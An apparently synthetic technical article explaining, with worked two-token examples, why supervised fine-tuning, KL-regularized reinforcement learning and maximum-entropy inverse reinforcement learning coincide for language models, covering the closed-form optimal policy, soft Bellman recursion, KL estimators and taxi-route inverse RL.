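# When supervised fine-tuning, KL-regularized reinforcement learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same thing in language models

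## Text generation as a sequence of choices

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce its own responses, score each one with a number called the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more common. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it.

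Several theoretical papers have found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), KL-regularized reinforcement learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning overlap in language models and, under stated conditions, coincide. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the SFT objective is a special case of one inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It concludes that a model fine-tuned on examples learns a reward for every token as well as a way of writing, then extracts that reward and trains on it. These results bear on whether a model trained only to predict example text thereby learns what the text's writers were trying to achieve.

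### Prediction and purpose

People write to get something done, so a model that predicts their next word well should benefit from tracking what they are trying to do. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes this argument and tests it in a small experiment. The experiment imagines an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, even the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the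 average for the first kind of author, 89% of the output was of that kind.

Prediction alone was therefore enough for the network to keep track of who was writing. But as Andreas points out, the toy authors only listed facts; they had beliefs but no goals. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives newer evidence about goals by studying what a sender was trying to accomplish with a message. Probes could detect that intent in the models' inner layers, several layers before it drove the output. Whether it shaped the reply varied by model. For instance, models by default suggest improvements when shown someone's first finished creative project.

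The equivalence results concern the probabilities a model outputs, regardless of how it computes them. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) observes that every language model is optimal for some reward, though that reward may be neither smooth nor well-behaved. This holds for a model trained on gibberish as much as for one trained on careful prose, so we can't infer what the writers of the training text were aiming for from the existence of a reward alone. The important questions are which reward it is, how much of it the training data determines, and whether it still describes good writing on prompts the data did not cover.

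### Prefixes, tokens and a tree

To speak of a reward at all, one has to describe writing as a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning has a standard form for this, the Markov decision process: a set of situations (states), the moves open in each (actions), a rule that determines the next state, and a reward for each move. Rafailov and colleagues use the version that most later work shares, here called the token decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt $x$ plus all the tokens so far. The action is the next token. The next state is the old prefix with that token on the end:

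$$s_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t).$$

Appending a token to the text is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from sampling the token. The response ends when the model samples the end-of-sequence token, and there is no reward after that. In a chat model, the marker that ends the assistant's turn serves as this token.

Because each state contains everything that led to it, exactly one path leads to any given prefix. The states therefore form a tree, branching out from the prompt and never rejoining. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) contrasts this with a robot arm, where many different movements can end in the same joint position. When outcomes can be reached by different numbers of paths, a policy that chooses as randomly as possible among whole paths favours the outcomes with more paths. This bias cannot occur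 on a tree. For example, suppose that someone recorded only how many times each letter occurs in a two-letter string of As and Bs. There are three outcomes, and the mixed one can be reached by two routes, AB and BA. The policy would reach the mixed outcome half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, although nothing else favours it. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) contains a similar case, in which an outcome with two routes receives twice its proper weight.

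When a language model calls a tool such as a search engine, the environment inserts text that the model did not write and could not foresee. Siboni notes that the process is still a tree, because the context records whatever the tool returned, but the model's choice no longer fully determines the next state. Tree structure and determinism are therefore separate assumptions, and some of the equivalences need both.

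A coarser description treats the whole response as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) presents this response-level version alongside the token-level one. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after one step. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences, has mostly taken this view, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents it as the standard set-up. Both descriptions give each response the same probability, but the response-level one allows reward only at the end of the response, while the token-level one allows it on any token. Rafailov and colleagues point out that ordinary practice mixes the two awkwardly, since developers learn the reward for whole responses and then run an optimizer that works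 token by token.

### Policy, reward and the example

In this vocabulary a language model is a policy, a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives a probability to each next token after each prefix. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A reward is a number $r(s_t, a_t)$ for adding a certain token to a certain prefix, and the reward of a response is the sum over its tokens. If only the finished response earns anything, every term but the last is zero.

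Most of the results involve a second policy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed while the first one changes. It is usually a saved copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning.

A small example illustrates the formulas. It has one prompt, a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and responses of exactly two tokens, so no end-of-sequence token is needed. The reference model begins with A with probability 0.5. After A it writes A again with probability 0.8, and after B it writes A with probability 0.5.

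| Response | First token | Second token | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| AB | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

### Supervised fine-tuning and teacher forcing

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering. Asked for the capital of France, it may carry on with a list of similar questions. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter uses this case to explain why developers fine-tune on examples of prompts with good responses. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that it skips the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict users' questions:

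$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data set. The loss is large when the model gives low probability to what the example's author wrote next. Minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the data are most probable.

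Suppose the data contain the response AB and fine-tuning starts from the example's reference model. The model's probability for A after the prompt is 0.5, so the first term of the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Its probability for B after A is 0.2, so the second term is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The loss for AB is 2.303, and for BA it would be 1.386.

The prefix in the second term comes from the example, not the model. On its own, the model would begin with B half of the time, but the training step never follows that branch. Training each prediction on the true preceding tokens is called teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits the technique to Williams and Zipser in 1989 and describes the mismatch between training, which checks predictions on true prefixes, and use, where the model runs on prefixes it generated itself. Robotics researchers have the same worry about the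 same method, which they call behavioral cloning, meaning imitation by supervised prediction of the demonstrator's next action. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) draws that parallel and lists the resulting problems, chiefly that small errors lead the model to prefixes unlike any in its data.

### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

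Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a policy on the token tree it adds up the uncertainty at each step, averaged over the prefixes that the policy itself reaches:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

The reference model in the example has an entropy of 1.290. Four equally likely responses would give 1.386, the maximum, and a model that always wrote AA would have an entropy of zero.

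To compare two distributions, the field relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It is the average, over samples from $P$, of how much more probable each sample is under $P$ than under $Q$. Since the samples come from the first argument, swapping the two changes the result. Forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}, \text{model})$, with samples from the target. Reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}, \text{target})$, with samples from the model.

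The forward and reverse KL can differ enormously. Suppose training changes the example's policy only after a first A, so that it now always writes a second A. Its responses are then AA with probability 0.50, BA and BB with 0.25 each, and AB never. With the reference model as the target, the reverse KL is small, at 0.112, because the new policy never samples AB. The forward KL is infinite, because the target produces AB with probability 0.10 and the new policy gives it probability zero.

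Both directions appear in ordinary training, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, sets out. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL from the distribution of the data to the model, since the two quantities differ by an amount that does not depend on the model. Reverse KL is the usual penalty in reinforcement learning, where the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

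The coefficient $\beta$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, so lowering it lets the policy move further to gain reward. An entropy bonus is a special case. When all responses have the same length, as in the example, rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalizing reverse KL from a reference model that gives every token equal probability. When length can vary, the two differ by a penalty for each extra token.

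The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models from 2026, were trained with reinforcement learning but without the penalty, and that Kimi's recipe has no reference model at all. Results that assume the objective above need further argument before they can be applied to such models.

### What "equivalent" can mean

Papers in this area use "equivalent" for at least four different relations between training methods. Each later section states which one it proves.

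The strictest relation is *same loss*, in which the two losses are equal for every candidate model, up to a constant factor or offset. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a result of this type. When state transitions are deterministic, its inverse reinforcement learning loss equals $\beta$ times the negative log-likelihood on any finite set of demonstrations. If the environment adds randomness, as a search tool does, the losses still agree on average over the demonstrator's behaviour, but they differ by an extra term on a finite sample.

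Two methods can also have the *same gradient*, meaning they push the parameters in the same direction by the same amount, even if their losses look different. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows this for SFT and a variant of SPIN, an algorithm that trains a model to favour the demonstrations over its own samples. The gradients are equal on average because the model's samples contribute a term that averages to zero. The proof holds whichever policies the model can represent, but a real SPIN run uses a limited number of samples, which add noise that SFT does not have.

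*Same optimum over all policies* is a weaker relation. It means that both methods would have the same optimal policy if the model could represent any probability distribution. Forward and reverse KL to a common target are related this way, since each is zero only when the model matches the target exactly. They may behave quite differently during training.

Real networks cannot represent every policy, so the most relevant relation in practice is *same optimum within a limited model class*. Two objectives can share an optimum over all policies but not within a limited class. Suppose the example allows only models whose second token does not depend on the first, and the target is again the reference model. No such model can match the target. The one that minimizes forward KL writes A as its second token with probability 0.65, and the one that minimizes reverse KL does so with probability 0.667.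 The difference is slight in an example this small, but it comes entirely from the restriction.

Swamy and colleagues prove agreement within a policy class for preference training, provided that the reward models can express exactly the same scores as the policies' log-probabilities. When they add a reference model, the proof also requires the best of all policies to be in that class.

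## From a reward to a policy: solving the KL-regularized problem

Given a reward and a reference model, exactly one policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, and a short formula gives its probabilities. The proof also shows that, apart from a constant, the objective is −β times a policy's reverse KL divergence from that best policy. Maximizing the objective and minimizing this divergence are therefore equivalent in the strictest sense, that of having the same loss.

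### The closed form

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define a distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

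The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference model cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer and $\beta\log Z$ is the maximum score. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, called this equation remarkable and wrote that they had not found it in the literature on regularized reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already derived it for β = 1 in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

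*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, assuming that β is positive, the reward has an upper bound, and the reference model gives some probability to anything the policy writes. The formula can only rescale the reference model's probabilities, so a response that the reference model writes once in a billion tries needs a reward of about 20.7β just to cancel that factor.

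If a network cannot represent $\pi^*$, the identity still holds for the policies it can represent, so training pushes the network toward the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

### The example with a reward

In the two-token example, suppose AB has a reward of ln 4 (about 1.386) and the other responses have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then 4 for AB and 1 for the rest.

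| Response | Reference probability | Factor | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.308 |
| AB | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.308 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.192 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.192 |

The products add up to Z = 1.3. AB was a quarter as probable as AA under the reference model, and the reward makes the two equally probable under the optimal policy. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.427 and a KL penalty of 0.164, for a score of 0.262, which is ln 1.3. The reference model scores 0.139. A policy that always wrote AB would get the full reward of 1.386 but have a KL penalty of 2.303, for a score of −0.916.

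The temperature decides how far the policy goes:

| β | AA | AB | BA and BB, each | Best score, β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.100 | 0.458 |
| Near zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.386 |

The best score ranges from the reference model's average reward to the highest available reward. The bottom row shows what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

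### One token at a time

The closed form requires a sum over every possible response. On the token tree, the same sum can proceed backwards from the ends of the responses, one token at a time. Set the soft value $V$ of a finished response to zero. Then, for each prefix $s$ and next token $a$, with $s'$ the prefix after $a$ joins it,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

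This is the soft Bellman recursion. The soft value lies close to the largest $Q$ when β is small and close to the reference model's average $Q$ when β is large. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

To check that this agrees with the response-level formula, multiply the token probabilities along a response. Each exponent contains $Q(s,a)-V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$, so every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the total reward and the prompt's soft value remain:

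$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - V(\text{prompt}), \qquad V(\text{prompt}) = \beta\log Z.$$

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* for any process with deterministic transitions. The result holds for each response, not just on average, so we can also use it to recover a reward from a policy.

In the example, V(A) = ln(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.470 and V(B) = 0, so V(prompt) = ln(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.262. After A, the optimal policy writes B with probability 0.2 × 4 / 1.6 = 0.5. It writes A first with probability 0.5 × 1.6 / 1.3 = 0.615, up from 0.5, although the first token itself gets no reward.

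Adjusting each token only for its immediate reward, without the recursion, would leave the first token at 0.5 and give all four responses probability 0.25. The score would be 0.235 instead of 0.262. Xie and colleagues extend the identity to cover such mistakes. For any guess at $Q$, the log ratio equals the reward, minus the prompt value computed from the guess, plus the guess's errors, each measured as the guessed $Q$ minus the value the recursion requires. Here the guess sets $Q$ to 0 for an opening A, where the recursion requires 0.470, and its prompt value is 0. The log ratio for AB is therefore 1.386 − 0.470 = 0.916, which is ln(0.25/0.10).

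Two ways of making a model more confident differ in the same way. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, take the reference model's own log-probability of a response as the reward. The optimal policy then raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalizes. Low-temperature sampling applies the power to each token separately, and Tomihari and Sato prove that the difference in results depends on how spread out the continuations of each token are. With β = 1 in the example, squaring token by token leaves the probability that A comes first at 0.5, while squaring whole responses raises it to 0.576 because what follows A is more predictable.

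### When the environment adds randomness

A tool call breaks the cancellation, because the model chooses the query but not the result. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows what happens if one applies the response-level formula anyway. The recursion becomes, for β = 1,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')}\right],$$

which overrates risky actions. Suppose that a search returns a useful result or a misleading one with equal probability, and that the soft values after them are 2 and −2. The average is 0, but the formula credits the search with 1.325, as if the policy could make useful results more likely. Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and uses the plain average:

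$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The corrected recursion gives the best policy a model can carry out. But when transitions are random, the soft values no longer cancel along each transcript, so the log ratio no longer equals reward minus a constant. Xie and colleagues restrict their results to deterministic transitions for this reason.

### Entropy and the uniform reference

For responses of equal length, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference model. The uniform reference cancels out of the closed form, so π* is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. In the example, a uniform reference would give AB a probability of 4/7, or 0.571, and each other response 0.143.

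A non-uniform reference adds no generality, because it can move into the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right] + \beta H(\pi).$$

The adjusted reward in the example is ln 0.4 for both AA and AB and ln 0.25 for both BA and BB, and maximizing it with an entropy bonus gives back the policy in the first table. Levine makes the same adjustment token by token, which allows the derivations to assume a uniform prior. The same theory therefore covers KL and entropy regularization, but the corresponding rewards differ by β times the reference model's log-probability, so anyone who infers a reward has to say which regularizer it goes with.

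### Where the formula came from

Control theorists had the formula before anyone used it on language models. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, studied a controller that can rescale the transition probabilities of a random process but pays a KL cost for doing so. The best controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by the exponential of the next state's value and renormalizes. Todorov also found that exponentiating the values makes the recursion linear. In the present notation, $z(s) = e^{V(s)/\beta}$ satisfies

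$$z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\,z(s').$$

In the example, z is 1.6 after A, 1 after B and 1.3 at the prompt. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) considers a fair coin whose heads cost 1 and whose tails are free. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. Few physical systems let a controller freely set the probabilities of the next state, but a language model does, since choosing a token is choosing the next prefix.

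Xie and colleagues credit the KL-regularized recursion to Ziebart's work of 2008 and 2010, which started from the maximum-entropy principle. Levine's 2018 tutorial explains this work in terms of probability. It treats $e^{r}$ as the probability that an action is "optimal" and derives the distribution of behaviour given that every action was optimal. The reward cannot be positive, since a probability cannot exceed one, but subtracting the highest reward from every reward meets this requirement without changing π*.

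Korbak and colleagues applied this interpretation to language models, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. It suggests a way to sample from π* without training. We draw a response from the reference model, keep it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, and otherwise draw again. In the example, this procedure keeps AB every time and the other responses a quarter of the time, so it accepts 32.5% of draws. The accepted responses follow π* exactly. The method becomes impractical when good responses are rare and β is small.

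Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the KL term produces degenerate text, while minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well, so they attribute the good results to the divergence. The identity can't settle this, since it makes the two descriptions equal. Their argument also concerns the optimum, which training without a penalty may never approach, and large models have now been trained that way.

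They also concede that their account does not explain why Bai and colleagues found that reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The closed form does predict this for small departures from the reference model. To leading order, the gain in reward is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. At β = 2 in the example, the approximation gives a gain of 0.103, and the true gain is 0.113. The prediction would cover a whole training run only if the policies along the way stayed near the optima for successively lower temperatures.

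### What training does instead

Nobody computes π* for a real model, because the backward recursion needs a value for every prefix, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion two-token prefixes. The usual algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, follow a policy gradient, raising the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score. They can find a good response only if they sample it. Xie and colleagues construct a case with two responses where one such procedure, which learns from preferences between its own samples, needs a number of rounds exponential in 1/β to find the better one.

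Other methods use the closed form more directly. Fan describes reward-weighted fine-tuning, which draws responses from the reference model, weights each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and runs ordinary SFT on them. This targets the same π* but minimizes the forward KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues train on the log-ratio identity. They estimate V(prompt) once by sampling from the reference model, then train the policy to make V(prompt) plus β times the log ratio match the reward. The identity holds for every response, so the method can learn from old runs and other models' outputs. It solved a larger share of programming-contest problems within ten attempts than PPO did.

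### Estimating the penalty

Policy-gradient methods must also estimate the KL penalty from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine the two most common estimators. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ for each sampled token, they are

$$\text{K1} = -\log\rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

Both average to the true reverse KL divergence, and K3 varies less from sample to sample. But training needs the gradient, and the model's parameters affect the average in two ways, by changing the estimate for a given sample and by changing which samples appear:

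$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}] + \mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first term, while subtracting it from the reward gives only the second. For K1, the first term averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, and putting it in the loss adds only noise, with no penalty. For K3, neither term is enough by itself. Putting K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, gives the gradient of a token-level forward KL divergence.

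To illustrate the errors, the example uses a reference model that writes A after A with probability 0.8. Let $p$ be the trained model's probability for the same token. The table gives the slope of the penalty with respect to $p$; a negative slope pushes $p$ up, towards 0.8. The last column gives results from the language-model runs of Shah and colleagues.

| Penalty | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.1 | Training runs |
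|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | −1.39 | −3.58 | – |
| K1 in reward | −1.39 | −3.58 | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | −0.19 | +4.19 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | −1.20 | −7.78 | Stable |

At p = 0.1, using K3 in the reward pushes the model away from its reference instead of toward it. When the model samples a token to which the reference assigns a much higher probability, ρ is large, so the penalty is large and training makes the token even rarer.

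Shah and colleagues first tested the estimators on a small model of binary sequences whose exact gradient is known, using 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only the estimator with K1 in the reward was unbiased. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with five sampled responses per question and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Training with K3 in the reward failed at every β.

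K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, the other stable choice. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the Qwen model was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and those versions also beat K3 in the loss in a shorter Qwen experiment. Shah and colleagues could not fully explain the gap between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. The trained models differed in forward KL divergence and entropy, but neither difference accounted for the scores.

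Even with a correct gradient, the penalty may not help. Accuracy fell as β rose, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best. The penalty did help when responses came from an outdated copy of the model, as happens in large asynchronous training systems. In that setting, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

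The choice of estimator also changes the policy that training converges to. With the example's reward and β = 1, the closed form gives B a probability of 0.5 after A. Training with K1 in the reward converges to the same value, but training with K3 in the loss converges to 0.544, so the resulting model's log ratio differs from the one the closed form assumes.

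## From demonstrations to a reward: why maximum likelihood is inverse reinforcement learning here

The closed form turns a reward into a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. For language models, its standard version minimizes the same loss as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), apart from the factor β and an offset that does not depend on the reward, provided that only the model adds text after the prompt. If tools or users also add replies, the two losses no longer match on finite data unless the reward takes one particular form.

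### Taxi routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict how taxi drivers choose routes. They had GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and a map with over 300,000 road segments. They described each route $y$ by a list of counts $f(y)$, such as miles of interstate and hard left turns, and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum of those counts, $r_\theta(y) = \theta\cdot f(y)$. They then had to find the weights $\theta$.

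The data do not settle this without a further assumption. With all weights at zero, every route is optimal, and many different mixtures of routes have the same average counts. Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle of maximum entropy: among all the distributions over routes that match the drivers' average counts, choose the most spread out, since any other would express a preference that the counts do not support. The solution is a Boltzmann distribution,

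$$P_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(y)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

which is the closed form of the last section with β = 1 and no reference model. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route 2.718 times as probable.

The competing approach applied a Boltzmann rule at each junction, scoring each turn by the best reward still available after it. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this favours routes with few branches. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has one possible ending, or B, which has two, and all three responses have equal reward. The Boltzmann rule gives the response that begins with A a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas maximum entropy gives each a third. Choosing token by token with the soft value also gives each a third, because the soft value is ln 2 higher after B than after A, so the policy begins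 with B two-thirds of the time.

On held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

### Choosing before the result is known

Roads do what drivers expect, but many environments do not. The entropy of a whole path then mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate:

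$$H(\text{path}) = H(\text{choices}) + H(\text{transitions}).$$

The first term is the causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far. The second term is the randomness of the environment, so a policy that maximizes the sum of the two terms favors actions with random outcomes. Suppose a model can either answer at once or run a search that returns one of two results with equal probability, and nothing earns any reward. Maximizing the entropy of whole paths makes the model search two-thirds of the time, because two of the three possible paths include the search. Maximizing causal entropy makes it search half the time.

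In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues handled random transitions by approximation, multiplying each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, writes this distribution as $q(y)\,e^{r(y)}/Z$, where $q$ is the part due to the environment alone. This approximation removes the bonus for randomness, and the model in the example again searches half of the time. But when the outcomes differ in reward, the formula still overrates gambles because, as Levine explains, the agent can in effect accept a penalty in exchange for better luck.

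*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) solved this by maximizing the causal entropy subject to the same matching of average counts, with the environment's probabilities held fixed. This gives the corrected soft Bellman recursion of the last section. The paper also proves that the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any policy, over all demonstrators whose average counts match the data. SFT minimizes log loss, so the choice of causal entropy already suggests a connection to maximum likelihood.

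Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to estimate preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes maximum causal entropy as nearly identical to these models, given some standard assumptions about the random part of each option's payoff.

For text, the 2008 and 2010 versions fit the same distribution. Transitions are deterministic, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, so the transition entropy is zero and the two methods' entropies are equal.

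### From matched averages to likelihood

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) explains that SFT imitates the demonstrator, but the forward KL divergence that SFT minimizes contains no reward. We can introduce one by starting from the maximum-entropy problem and deriving its loss.

First, replace the requirement that averages match with a penalty. Attach a weight $\theta$ to each feature, add $\theta$ times the mismatch to the entropy, and let the policy maximize the total. With a bar for the average over the demonstrations, the result is

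$$L(\theta) = \max_\pi\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta] + \beta H(\pi)\right\} - \bar r_\theta = V(x) - \bar r_\theta.$$

The weights now act as a reward, and the maximum is the soft value of the prompt. Minimizing $L$ means searching for a reward under which the demonstrations score almost as well as the best policy.

Second, use the identity from the last section, in which the intermediate soft values cancel along a response. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, it reads

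$$-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = V(x) - r_\theta(y).$$

Averaging over the demonstrations gives $L(\theta)$ on the right and β times the average negative log-likelihood on the left. The second step doesn't require a linear reward, so the result also holds when the reward is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note, though, that a nonlinear reward loses the original justification, since there are no longer fixed averages to match.

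If the regularizer is a KL penalty toward a reference model, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of $\beta H(\pi)$, and the identity becomes

$$V(x) - \bar r_\theta = \beta\left(\mathrm{NLL}(\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{NLL}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right),$$

where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The reference model's own likelihood does not depend on $\theta$, so it only shifts the loss.

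The slope of $L$ with respect to a feature's weight is the feature's average count in the model's outputs minus its average count in the demonstrations. Training therefore raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations, and stops when the two averages are equal for every feature.

### One data set, two fits

Suppose we have 130 demonstrations in the two-token world: 40 of AA, 40 of AB, 25 of BA and 25 of BB. With no restriction on the policy, maximum likelihood sets each probability to its observed frequency. A comes first in 80 of 130 demonstrations, so its probability as the first token is 0.615. After A, the second token is A in 40 of 80 cases, and after B it is A in 25 of 50, so both probabilities are 0.5.

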